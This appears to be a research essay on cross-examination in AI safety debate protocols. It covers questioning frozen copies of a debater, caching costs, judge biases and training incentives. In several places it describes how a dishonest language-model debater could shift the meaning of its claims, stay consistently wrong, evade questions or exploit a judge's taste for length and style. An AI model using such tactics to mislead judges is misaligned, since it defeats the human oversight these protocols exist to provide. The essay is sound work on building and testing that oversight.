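Competitive debaters already have strict limits on questioning. In American policy debate, two teams of two give four opening speeches of eight or nine minutes, and a three-minute cross-examination follows each one. The cross-examinations take up a little under a fifth of the speaking time. The rebuttals come afterwards and can't introduce new arguments. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former debater, recommends this structure as a model. The timing is sensible because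 each team can question a speech before deciding how to rebut it.

Two former debaters who have run AI debate experiments, David Africa and Ethan Elasky, replied that people can learn more from human formats about how debate fails than about how to design it. Africa described debaters adopting buzzwords and speaking very fast because judges reward it. Policy debaters read at around 300 words a minute to fit more into their time, and a model with a character limit might similarly use abbreviations that the judge can't follow. Elasky added that the most competitive formats have become games with hardly any rules beyond the two sides, the speech times and a topic that debaters often ignore.

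Barnes was more hopeful in the interview with Filan, arguing that poor human debates are only weak evidence against AI debate because few people have tried to design formats that favour the truth. Even so, Africa and Elasky seem right about these limits. A policy debater questions a live opponent who can adapt, and can't put the same question to ten copies of that opponent. Elasky also pointed out that human debaters must present their whole case in the opening speeches, whereas an AI debate may develop only the branches in dispute. New ambiguous statements can therefore appear in every round, which is a reason to allow some questions in each round instead of one block at the start.

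### A sample set of limits

The following limits are a proposal that nobody has tested in debates between language models. The threshold of three copies assumes that honest copies stray about 5% of the time.

| Limit | Proposed setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | Two per debater per round; unused ones carry over | New ambiguities appear in each round |
| Repeats | Ten copies, fixed before the first answer | The examiner can't stop at a convenient answer |
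| What the examiner may quote | Any answer, always with the full tally | One stray answer in ten then looks like what it is |
| When disagreement counts | At least three of ten copies contradict the debater's stated reading | Catches 62% of debaters whose copies give another reading 30% of the time, and 1% of honest ones |
| Follow-ups | Two, to a copy the program picks from those giving the most common answer | Clears up vagueness without letting the examiner pick the weakest copy |
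| Question length | 200 characters, one question, naming the step it concerns | Leaves little room for argument and excludes irrelevant traps |
| Answer length | 200 characters, shortened by the copy and never cut off | Forces a choice but leaves room for a qualification |
| Answer form | Listed readings in shuffled order, plus "neither" with an explanation | Easy to count without forcing a false answer |
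| Refusals | One free rewording, then no reliance on the claim until the debater defines it | Evasion has a price, but only if the claim matters |

With six questions in a debate, an honest debater would have about a 7% chance of at least one false alarm. If practice debates show a stray rate of 20%, the same threshold would flag an honest debater on about a third of questions, so the team would need a higher threshold or clearer questions.

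## What the extra questioning costs to run

Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. Text that a model writes costs several times as much as text it reads, and providers give a large discount on text it has read recently. A frozen copy rereads a snapshot that the live debater has usually processed already, reads a new question, and writes an answer.

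### The cost of one question

Suppose the examiner puts a question of q tokens to k copies, and each copy starts from a snapshot of S tokens. Each copy writes r tokens of private reasoning and an answer of a tokens. The cost is then

```
cost = k × [ S × p_read + q × p_in + (r + a) × p_out ]
```

Here p_in is the price of an input token and p_out is the price of an output token. Providers bill private reasoning as output. If the copy has to process the snapshot from scratch, p_read equals p_in. If it can reuse earlier computation, p_read is the much lower price for cached input. The formula leaves out the cost of the examiner's work, but the examiner writes each question only once, however many copies answer it.

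Reading the snapshot costs as much as writing the reply when S = (r + a) × p_out / p_read, where S is the snapshot's length in tokens, r and a are the numbers of reasoning and answer tokens, and p_out and p_read are the prices per token of writing the reply and reading the snapshot. On Claude Opus 5.5, a million tokens cost $4 as input, $0.20 as cached input and $20 as output. With 768 tokens of private reasoning and a 50-token answer, the two costs are equal when the snapshot is about 4,100 tokens long if uncached, or about 82,000 if cached. Without the reasoning, those lengths fall to 250 and 5,000 tokens. The table gives the cost of asking ten copies one question.

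| Snapshot | Reading it, no reuse | Reading it, full reuse | Reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | $0.08 | $0.004 | $0.16 |
| 20,000 tokens | $0.80 | $0.04 | $0.16 |
| 200,000 tokens | $8.00 | $0.40 | $0.16 |

Most of the money in a short debate pays for the copies' reasoning, but when the debate covers long documents, most of it pays for reading them, unless the program can reuse that computation. Reasoning takes a larger share again if the copies reason for longer, and at 5,000 tokens per copy the last column rises to about $1.

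### How prefix caching works

A language model calculates numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. These numbers depend only on the model's weights and the text so far, so when two requests begin with the same text, the server can calculate the numbers for that shared opening once and store them for reuse, which is called prefix caching.

vLLM, a free program for running open-weight models, does it in four steps, which vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* sets out:

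1. The server divides the context into blocks with a fixed number of tokens.
2. It computes a fingerprint for each full block from the tokens in the block and the fingerprint of the block before it. Each fingerprint therefore depends on everything that came earlier.
3. When a new request arrives, the server computes its fingerprints in the same way and looks them up in order.
4. It reuses the stored numbers up to the first block that doesn't match, and calculates the rest.

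With blocks of four tokens, a request that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier request can reuse only the first eight, because the third block only partly matches.

A snapshot taken right after A2 in the iceberg debate is identical to the start of A's live context, so a copy can reuse nearly all of the cached numbers and compute only those for the question and its own reply. SGLang, a similar program, has a "fork" command that makes parallel copies of a prompt. According to LMSYS's *Fast and Expressive LLM Inference with RadixAttention and SGLang* (2024), SGLang keeps the numbers for the model's replies as well as its prompts, so A2 is already in the cache when the examiner asks about it.

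Sharing a cache doesn't let the copies communicate, because the shared values contain nothing from after the snapshot. The one risk is that later requests may reuse corrupted blocks, as a reply in the vLLM forum thread *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout* warns. Ten copies using the same corrupted blocks could all go wrong together, so a team that gets a strange unanimous answer should repeat the question with caching off.

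### What breaks the reuse

Deleting B1 from the middle of the context changes every fingerprint after it, so the server has to process A2 again even though its wording is the same. A new system prompt changes the fingerprints from the first block onward. The unedited snapshot, which earlier sections recommend for other reasons, therefore also takes the least compute to process. A copy with the whole debate removed can reuse only the instructions, but there is little else to process.

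Some less obvious changes have the same effect:

- **Reasoning settings.** According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, changing the settings for private reasoning always prevents reuse of the conversation's messages. A team that lowers the setting for its copies may save on output and pay more for input. OpenAI lets developers change the reasoning effort on newer models by adding an item at the end of the conversation, which leaves the opening part intact.
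- **Tools.** A copy shouldn't be able to search the web, but removing the search tool changes the start of the context. OpenAI recommends leaving the tool's definition in place and switching off its use. On Anthropic's interface that switch also prevents reuse of the messages, so there the program should change nothing and refuse any calls the copy makes.
- **Training updates.** New weights produce new numbers for the same text. vLLM includes the identity of any adapter (a small set of trained weights added to a model) in its fingerprints, so a copy can't pick up numbers from a different version by mistake. A trainer who finishes the questioning before the next update keeps the discount.
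- **Recurrent layers.** Some newer models, such as Kimi K3, combine ordinary layers with recurrent ones, which keep a running summary instead of separate numbers for each token. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) explains that the server can resume such a model only from points where it saved that summary. If it saved none at the snapshot, it has to recalculate from the last earlier one.

If both debaters argue about the same long document, the program should put the document before the text that assigns each side. Both debaters and all their copies can then share the computation for the document.

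### Prices and lifetimes

Anthropic and OpenAI charge slightly more than the normal input price to write text to the cache and much less to read it back. These were the prices per million tokens for one model from each company in late 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation and an OpenAI price list.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $4 | $2 |
| Cache write | $5 | $2.50 |
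| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Output | $20 | $10 |
| Shortest opening the cache accepts | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Standard lifetime | 5 minutes | at least 30 minutes |
| Longer lifetime | 1 hour, with writes at $8 | at least 12 hours, with writes at $5 |

At GPT-6 Sol's rates, writing the snapshot to the cache once and reading it nine times costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once without a cache, compared with 10 times as much for processing ten copies without a cache. But a debate in the 2020 format can be too short to cache, since the minimum is 1,024 tokens. A 250-character argument is about 60 tokens, so several rounds and brief instructions may fall below that minimum.

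Anthropic counts the cache's five-minute lifetime from the start of a request, and each use restarts the timer at no charge. If the live debater spends four minutes writing, the examiner has about one minute left to start a copy at the discounted price. vLLM has no timer and discards the least recently used cache blocks when memory runs out.

Sending ten copies at the same instant can lose the caching discount altogether, because on Anthropic's service a cache entry becomes available only once the first response has started. If a 20,000-token snapshot isn't yet cached, reading it with ten simultaneous copies of Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $1.00. Starting one copy and waiting for its first words before starting the other nine reduces that to about $0.14. OpenAI keeps caches on individual machines and may send requests to other machines when there are more than 15 a minute, so asking ten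 copies two questions each could lose some of the savings.

### A worked example

A team that trained models to debate in 2026 published an estimate of its running costs. Each debate had four visible turns and two passages of private reasoning, totaling about 10,000 input tokens and 4,500 output tokens. A training step used 512 debates. At $0.12 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, generating those debates cost about $1.30. Training on roughly 8,000 tokens per debate at $0.36 per million added about $1.50. The team put the total at around $2.50, although these figures come to $2.78.

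The next table gives the extra cost per step, rounded to the nearest ten cents, of asking ten questions per debate. Each question goes to one copy with a 1,750-token snapshot, the average input length in the estimate above. Putting one question to ten copies would cost the same. Each question and each answer is 50 tokens, or about 200 characters. The right-hand columns use the prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because the service has since retired the 30-billion-parameter model in the estimate.

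| Extra cost per step | At the estimate's prices | Newer model, no reuse | Newer model, snapshots in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the snapshots | $1.10 | $4.00 | $0.80 |
| Questions and answers | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| **Total without private reasoning** | **$1.20** | **$4.50** | **$1.30** |
| 768 tokens of reasoning per copy | $1.20 | $5.20 | $5.20 |
| **Total with private reasoning** | **$2.40** | **$9.70** | **$6.50** |

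At the estimate's prices, questioning raises the cost of a step from $2.50 to about $3.70 without private reasoning, or $4.90 with it. A run of 100 steps would cost about $370 or $490 instead of $250. On the newer model, a step without questioning costs about $10.20, so ten copies with cached snapshots add about an eighth to that cost if they don't reason privately and nearly two thirds if they do.

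These totals are illustrative, and several things would raise them. Writing one question adds about 23 cents per step at the estimate's prices if the examiner also reasons for 768 tokens. Training on the copies' answers would add $3.40 to $4.80, because the trainer must process each copy's whole context. The number of copies matters most. The sample limits in the previous section allow each debater six questions in a three-round debate, with ten copies per question, or 120 copies per debate. Even with snapshots this short, the step would then cost about $17 without private reasoning and $31 with it. A team could afford that for a few important debates, but probably not for every debate in a training run.

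### Delay, storage and the judge's reading

Copies can run in parallel, so questioning ten takes about as long as questioning the slowest one. Follow-up questions have to run one after another, because the examiner must read each answer before asking about it. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and reasons for 768 tokens before each question and each answer, one question adds about 16 seconds, and two follow-ups bring the total to about 49. Caching helps little here because, according to vLLM, it speeds up reading the prompt but not generating new tokens.

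A training step can't finish until its slowest debate does, so a few long exchanges can leave expensive hardware idle. API rate limits can also force copies to wait for one another. Cached tokens count towards OpenAI's limit on tokens per minute but not towards Anthropic's, which matters when ten copies each read a 200,000-token snapshot.

A 1,750-token snapshot takes up about 7 kilobytes as text. Its cached keys and values take up about 170 megabytes in a model with 48 layers that stores 1,024 two-byte numbers per layer for each token. For 512 debates, the cache takes up 88 gigabytes, more than many graphics processors can hold. The program should therefore save the text permanently and keep the cache only temporarily, rebuilding it from the text when needed.

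For long debates, SGLang can move the cached numbers to ordinary memory or to an external store. LMSYS tested this with 48 clients, each holding a 60-round conversation that grew by about 4,100 tokens per round. The system processed 9,400 prompt tokens a second with graphics memory alone and 145,500 with the external store, including reused tokens. The test used ordinary conversations, but parallel debates with frozen copies would put a similar load on memory.

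The extra questioning adds little work for the judge, who sees only quoted exchanges. An exchange is at most 400 characters, which a person can read in under 20 seconds. But if each debater quoted all six of its exchanges, reading them would take more than three of the judge's ten minutes. For a model acting as judge, an extra 100 tokens in each of 512 debates would cost less than a cent in total at the prices in the estimate.

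### Ways to spend less

The examiner could question only claims that are in dispute. This avoids questions that couldn't have affected the result, but it conflicts with the advice to question a copy before choosing an objection, which is meant to keep the questions from revealing the attack. A reasonable compromise is to question the two or three claims the examiner might dispute, and choose an objection afterwards.

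Questioning only a random share of debates cuts the cost of questioning in proportion. Suppose shifting the meaning of a word raises a dishonest debater's chance of winning by 30 percentage points when nobody questions its copies, and lowers it by 50 when somebody does. The trick then lowers the debater's average chance of winning if the program questions more than 37.5% of debates. Debaters must not know in advance which debates it will question, so the program has to save snapshots in all of them. Random questioning suits training, where average results shape the model. It doesn't protect a debate that goes unquestioned, so it's a poor choice when a single decision matters a lot.

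Capping private reasoning saves the most in short debates. In the worked example, a cap of 200 tokens would cut the cost of reasoning from about $1.20 to $0.30 per step. A copy probably needs little reasoning to report whether "displacement" included the air, and a short cap leaves it less room to plan an evasive answer. But a copy that reasons less than the live debater is not quite the same debater, and honest copies may give more stray answers. A team should measure this effect before relying on a cap.

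The program can also stop early by a fixed rule. It asks three copies first, and asks the other seven only if at least one of the three contradicts the debater's stated reading. The examiner doesn't decide when to stop. If honest copies stray 5% of the time, a question needs four copies on average instead of ten. But the rule weakens detection. With the threshold of three contradictions, the program would catch 50% of debaters whose copies give another reading 30% of the time, down from 62% when it always asks all ten. I would start with this rule in training, where the saving recurs in every debate, and keep all ten copies for debates whose individual outcomes matter.

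Accepting slower processing can also lower the cost. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists its batch service at half the standard rate. A team can use this service by running many debates together, one stage at a time, if it doesn't mind waiting for each stage to finish.

### What the same money would buy elsewhere

To justify its cost, cross-examination should improve a debate more than other uses of the same budget would. In the worked example, a fifth turn would cost roughly $0.50 per step, assuming 3,500 tokens of input, 768 of output and 1,000 more tokens of training. Ten copies without private reasoning therefore cost about as much as two extra turns, and ten copies with it cost about as much as four or five. The money could also buy more verdicts. If a judge model costs the same per token as the debaters and reads about 3,300 tokens, adding one verdict to every debate costs $0.20 per step. The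 cost of ten copies without private reasoning would then buy about six extra verdicts per debate, and the cost of ten copies with it would buy about twelve.

A fair experiment would give each of these alternatives the same total budget, including the examiner's reasoning and any copies that fail. The plain debates should use prefix caching too, or cross-examination will look cheaper than it is. Since a cached token can cost a twentieth as much as an ordinary one, the experimenters should report tokens as well as dollars. If the judges are human, they should also get equal reading time. Another group should put the same questions to the live debater, at nearly the same cost, so that the experimenters can tell whether any improvement comes from questioning a copy that hasn't seen the rest of the debate or just from asking questions.

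## Showing the questions and answers to the judge

The judge should not see most of the copies' answers. If each debater puts six questions to ten copies, the answers can come to about 4,000 words. Reading them would take more than 15 minutes, and the judges in OpenAI's 2019 experiments had at most ten minutes for the whole debate. Barnes and colleagues therefore kept the questioning outside the main thread, and only exchanges the examiner quotes enter the transcript.

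More text can also make a judge less accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, accuracy fell significantly after the second round. Extra rounds didn't change the accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger judge.

Because a quoted exchange takes the place of an argument, the examiner has little reason to quote anything that doesn't help its case.

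### A sample entry

Suppose B has questioned ten copies of A taken directly after A2, where A wrote that the iceberg's displacement increases. In A3, A said that it meant only the ice. B now quotes the exchange, and the judge sees this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Questioned | Ten frozen copies of A |
| Statement | A2: "the iceberg sinks lower in the water and its displacement increases" |
| What the copies had seen | Everything A had read or written up to the end of A2, and nothing later |
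| Question from B | Does "displacement" in A2 cover the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice? |
| Answer quoted | Ice and air. I meant everything the iceberg takes up below the waterline. |
| All answers | Ice and air: 8. Only the ice: 2. Neither: 0. |
| A in the main thread | A3: "I meant only the ice." |
| Source | The debate program inserted this entry from its own record |

The 2020 rules require only the question, the answer and the name of the debater under questioning, so the other fields are additions. The third row protects an honest debater that learned something after A2. The tally shows whether the quoted answer was typical. The program should also copy the sentence from A3, because B might otherwise paraphrase it unfairly.

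The rules should allow no new exchanges in the last turn, because if B quotes one then, A has no chance to explain an apparent contradiction. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates human judges got wrong, the correct debater hadn't responded adequately to its opponent.

### Who vouches for the entry

If B typed the entry itself, it could invent an answer or leave out the tally. B should instead write only the number of the exchange, and the program should insert the rest. Similarly, the 2020 rules saved space by letting a debater label a piece of text with a number and use that number in later arguments. The judge could trust that the number stood for exactly that text.

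Debate experiments have used the same division of labour for quotations. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, gave debaters a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debaters put their quotes between tags, and a program checked each quote against the passage and marked it as verified or unverified. Even a small copying error made a quote unverified. Radhakrishnan told the judge to trust only verified quotes. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But Radhakrishnan trained the judge and the debaters together and didn't compare debates with and without quotes, so the gain isn't evidence that the marks helped.

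Khan and colleagues did make that comparison, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The debaters could only argue in one version, only quote the story in another, and do both in a third. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotes alone. Without quotes, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up events in the story. It couldn't explain quotes away when it wasn't allowed to argue.

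Only part of this result carries over to frozen copies. A verified quote from the story is evidence on the question under debate, because the story settles that question. Verifying an answer from a copy of A shows only that the copy gave it, and the answer may still be false. The judge should therefore use it to hold A to one meaning of its claim, not as evidence about icebergs.

Checking quotes by matching text would also work poorly here. Khan and colleagues' program removed punctuation and capital letters, then looked for the quote anywhere in the story. If a copy answered "not only the ice but also the air", a debater could quote "only the ice", and the program would verify it. Inserting the whole answer prevents this. The program should also remove anything in a debater's own text that imitates the format of an entry.

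Marking an entry as genuine helps only if the judge uses the mark. With Khan and colleagues' first instructions, the judge model believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. They tested this on 150 questions by changing the marks on one side's quotes but not the words, and the judge's accuracy barely changed. After they explained the marks more explicitly, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were marked "unverified" and low when the correct side's were. A team can run the same test on cross-examination by changing the sample tally from eight and two to one and nine. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge isn't using the tally.

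### Three ways to use a contradiction

In the sample entry, eight of ten copies contradict what A said in A3. The rules have to say what follows from that.

| Use | What happens to A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The judge weighs it | The judge decides how much the conflict matters | A fluent excuse may persuade the judge |
| A separate check flags it | The judge sees a warning, then decides | The check may miss the context |
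| A rule settles it | A loses the debate | A false alarm defeats an honest debater |

An automatic loss is simple and gives the debater no chance to make excuses, but it can wrongly punish an honest debater whose copies give different answers. Under the sample limits proposed earlier, an honest debater has about a 7% chance of at least one false alarm, which could account for most of the 10% error rate that Barnes and colleagues were willing to accept.

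A separate check is easy to build when the copies choose from a list of readings. The program has the live debater choose from the same list before the debater sees the tally, then compares its choice with the copies' choice. If the answers are free text, another model has to decide whether both can be true. This model should see the two answers and A2, but not the debaters' arguments about them, so that neither debater can persuade it.

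The check is the best default for questions about meaning. It finds the conflict, and the judge decides whether the conflict affects the argument. An automatic rule is better suited to exact true-or-false claims, where wording causes less trouble. Even then, the debater should usually lose the claim rather than the whole debate.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

The 2020 instruction to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest encourages a judge to apply the automatic rule. Barnes and colleagues gave this instruction because finding evidence of a lie can be much easier than weighing two long arguments about unfamiliar physics, and the assumption lets the judge decide on that evidence alone.

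A judge looking for lies may mistake harmless differences for them. If one copy says "ice and air" and the live debater says "the whole berg", a judge who expects perfect honesty may treat the different wording as proof of deceit. One reader of the writeup pointed out that the result depends on how much judges reward a debater for being right about irrelevant points. A debater caught in a contradiction will argue, sometimes correctly, that the point doesn't matter.

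The instruction can keep its advantage and still guard against this. A judge could treat a contradiction as serious only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

- Is there no reasonable reading on which both statements are true?
- Does the debater's argument still depend on the claim?
- Did the copies have the evidence they needed to answer?
- Did enough copies give the conflicting answer to rule out a slip?

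Rohin Shah argued for punishing inconsistency more generally in the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), a summary of their team's recent work. He said that penalising debaters for inconsistency under cross-examination gives an advantage to any debater that answers honestly, so we should expect training to encourage honesty. This doesn't require anyone to have an honest model already. He claimed that honest answers beat any other strategy in a suitably designed game.

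A commenter, bhauth, objected that the debater now has two goals, to persuade the judge and to avoid changing its position on sub-arguments. The second goal is ill-defined, because someone has to decide whether all sub-arguments count equally and what to do when several depend on the same one. Shah pointed to earlier work on debate but didn't propose a way to weight the sub-arguments.

The objection is fair if the debater loses a fixed number of points per contradiction, but much weaker if a contradiction only stops the debater from using the claim. In that case, a contradiction about a claim that supports five sub-arguments defeats all five, while a contradiction about an unused detail has no effect. Shah's argument has a different weakness. Honest language models are sometimes inconsistent too, and a dishonest debater can be consistently wrong, so a penalty for inconsistency helps honesty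 only if dishonest debaters contradict themselves more often than honest ones.

### Length, order and style

Judges also respond to things unrelated to the evidence. Khan and colleagues had debaters write arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, favoured the longer ones. Model judges also changed their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, and sometimes remained more than 98% confident after reversing a decision. To limit these effects, the researchers kept each debater's arguments between 70 and 150 words and had every debate judged in both orders.

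Stronger models have since reduced these biases without removing them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped, and versions of the stronger MiniMax model changed 12–15%. A measure of how much meaningless padding affected the verdict fell from 0.547 to about 0.13.

The direction of the bias can also differ between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that three preferred longer answers, Claude preferred concise ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Style had a much larger effect than position. Swapping the order, the usual remedy, significantly harmed three of the models on a set of deliberately difficult examples. A correction that helps one model may hurt another, so a team has to test the judge it plans to use.

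*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that model judges may favour text they wrote. This bias should largely cancel out when both debaters are the same model, but not when only one of them is the same model as the judge.

People have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed debates about detective stories to 369 people. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Extra length alone shifted verdicts by an estimated 11.1 points, with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to 22.3. The researchers used only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so the effect may be smaller in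 ordinary debates.

People were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Some of this gap may come from differences between the stories rather than from speaking order, because there were only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Khan and colleagues found that position had little effect on people judging debates.

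Cross-examination can make these biases worse. A debater that quotes six exchanges may win partly because its side looks longer and more thoroughly documented. Keeping the 2020 rule that an exchange replaces an argument limits the difference. But an exchange can have 400 characters where an argument has 250, so the program should also give both sides the same total space.

The program can reverse the order of arguments that the debaters wrote simultaneously, but not of alternating turns, where B2 answers A2. Khan and colleagues kept names and answer letters out of the debaters' text so that they could swap the sides without rerunning the debate. Cross-examination entries must also leave these out, and the program must change the labels in every entry when it changes the order.

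### People and weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models as judges. Its October study covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued one side and answered questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could be due to chance.

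So debate corrected some mistakes, but 57.6% is not far above guessing and well below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted. The participants read about unfamiliar science, and none saw answers from frozen copies. The study therefore supports having people judge debates but does not measure how much cross-examination would add.

The results for models were more mixed than the title suggests:

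| Judge, without instructions to hold a belief | Before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models started far above the human participants, so they had fewer mistakes to correct. In another version, the researchers instructed the models to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. The models are no longer among the strongest available, but debate is designed to use a weak judge. Gemma's result shows how badly such a judge can do.

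Adding judges helped more when the judges were people than when they were models. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges added nothing to the gain from the debate. With models, increasing a panel from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Larger panels of models may not help because the judges tend to make the same mistakes, according to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. But Khan and colleagues gained four percentage points by taking a majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts, so repeated judging can still be worth testing.

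Judges' accuracy may also depend on what they look at. In Liu and colleagues' study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better judges may look for such evidence anyway, so this doesn't show that directing people's attention to it would help. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists. For cross-examination, a useful checklist question would be "Which step of the argument is false if the copy's answer is true?"

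People also need a label they won't misread. Khan and colleagues showed verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow, and 81% of the judges who answered a survey relied mostly on quotes. People could easily mistake a green answer from a frozen copy for a true statement, so "A's copy gave this answer" is a safer label than "verified".

No study has shown judges exchanges with frozen copies in different formats. The following settings are inferences from the experiments above.

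| Part of the display | For a person | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Show the question, the answer, the tally and the conflicting sentence, with other fields one click away | Include every field and explain what each one means |
| Order of the sides | Vary it between judges, since nobody can read a debate afresh | Judge both orders if tests show that this helps |
| Before the verdict | Ask which step the answer makes false, and how confident the judge is | Ask for the step, and check that changing the tally can change the verdict |
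| Several judges | Collect independent votes before any discussion | Use different models, and check that they make different mistakes |
| Choice of judge | Test people on debates with known answers | Test the exact model with and without the debate, and replace it if debate makes it worse |

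## Training debaters whose copies can be questioned

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each update to its weights makes the attempts that earned the most reward more likely. In a debate, the reward comes from the judge's verdict. Frozen copies complicate training because their answers affect who wins, and each update can change the debater, its copies and its opponent at once.

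### What the trainer has to decide

The trainer first decides which weights the copy runs on. By default, these are the weights that generated the statement being questioned. The trainer could instead question an older version from before debate training. Its answers might be more candid, but they wouldn't commit the current debater to anything.

The two debaters can also share weights. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes training a model to win debates against a copy of itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers used one set of weights for both roles. They note that the roles may interfere with each other's learning, but that separate weights would double the memory needed. Sharing weights also helps with cross-examination, because the 2020 argument assumes that the examiner can predict its opponent's copies.

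The trainer also has to decide whether to train on the copies' answers. If the program treats them as fixed text, no update rewards a copy for evading a question, though the answers still shift as the live debater's weights change. But only training on the answers would test whether cross-examination still works against a model that learns to evade it. In the DeepMind study, the program plays a debate up to a randomly chosen turn, samples several versions of that turn, finishes the debate from each, and trains only on the sampled turn. This method would also work if the chosen turn were a copy's answer. If the judge sees a tally of ten copies, though, changing one answer turns eight against two into seven against three, which will rarely change the verdict, so it would probably be better to resample all ten answers together.

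Training on answers can also teach copies to anticipate common attacks, even when each copy is isolated from its own debate. Suppose examiners attack step 1 of an argument in 80% of training debates. No copy sees the attack in its own debate, but over thousands of debates the updates make copies more likely to give whichever reading protects step 1, as if they had guessed the attack. Examiners can limit this by asking their questions before they choose an objection.

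The copy should normally receive the same reward as the live debater. If it were rewarded for helping the examiner, it would have an incentive to choose the interpretation that damages its own side, even when that side is honest. A bonus for agreeing with the other copies is also risky, because copies can get it as easily by giving a stock answer as by stating a real commitment.

The simplest way to reward the examiner is to use the verdict. The program samples several questions at the same point in a debate, finishes the debate for each one, and reinforces the questions that led to wins. A separate bonus for each contradiction would teach examiners to look for questions that make honest copies contradict themselves. But learning from the verdict alone may be slow, because a good question is rewarded only if the examiner then uses it well and the judge understands it.

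Barnes and colleagues also worried that if the judge rewards only perfect honesty, and not being less dishonest, training has no gradient, meaning that small improvements earn no extra reward. An automatic loss for any contradiction has this problem, because a debater whose copies conflict in three cases out of ten scores no better than one whose copies conflict in six. A reader of the writeup replied that if both debaters lie and the first one caught loses, the one who lies less has the advantage. For example, if one debater has a 10% chance of being caught in each round and the other has a 20% chance, the debater with the lower chance wins about 69% of the debates in which they aren't both caught in the same round. A penalty that grows with the number of contradictions would give a similar gradient without depending on who is caught first.

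Rewards that match a theory may still fail in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate with rewards designed to fit the theory's assumptions. They present the result as a case of incentive misalignment.

### Rock-paper-scissors between copies

A debater benefits from being predictable to its own copies but not to its opponent, which is also a copy. The rock-paper-scissors game that Barnes and colleagues used as a comparison has the same difficulty, because teammates must match each other's moves without secretly agreeing on one.

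Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and that the game is a draw if both teams mismatch (a case the writeup doesn't cover). If everyone plays at random, teammates match a third of the time and both teams average zero. If one team switches to always playing rock, it never mismatches, while its opponents mismatch two thirds of the time and lose those games. The remaining games average zero, so the rock team averages 2/3 of a point per game. Random play is therefore not an equilibrium. Always playing rock isn't one either, because the other team can beat it by always playing paper, which in turn loses to scissors, and so on.

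This game has no equilibrium. Without a shared secret, a team either mismatches some of the time, which gives away points, or always plays one move, which the other team can beat. Whatever one team does, the other can therefore find a fixed move that averages above zero. In an equilibrium both teams would have to average above zero, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. If each team could roll a die that only its own members see, the game would become ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which has an equilibrium where each team plays each move a third of the time.

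*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a closely related game. A footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right twice, but has forgotten the first choice by the second. The shot succeeds only if the choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. This game has no equilibrium unless the footballer can correlate the two choices. More generally, it is computationally hard to determine whether a game with forgetful players has an equilibrium. Connecting such games to team games is standard, and *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) describes earlier work that treats the two kinds as equivalent.

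Tewolde and colleagues describe a weaker kind of equilibrium that always exists, in which no player can gain by changing a single decision while its other decisions stay the same. Random play in the team game qualifies, because a player that switches to rock on its own still matches its teammate only a third of the time. But these equilibria can be very bad for the player. In this one, teammates contradict each other two thirds of the time.

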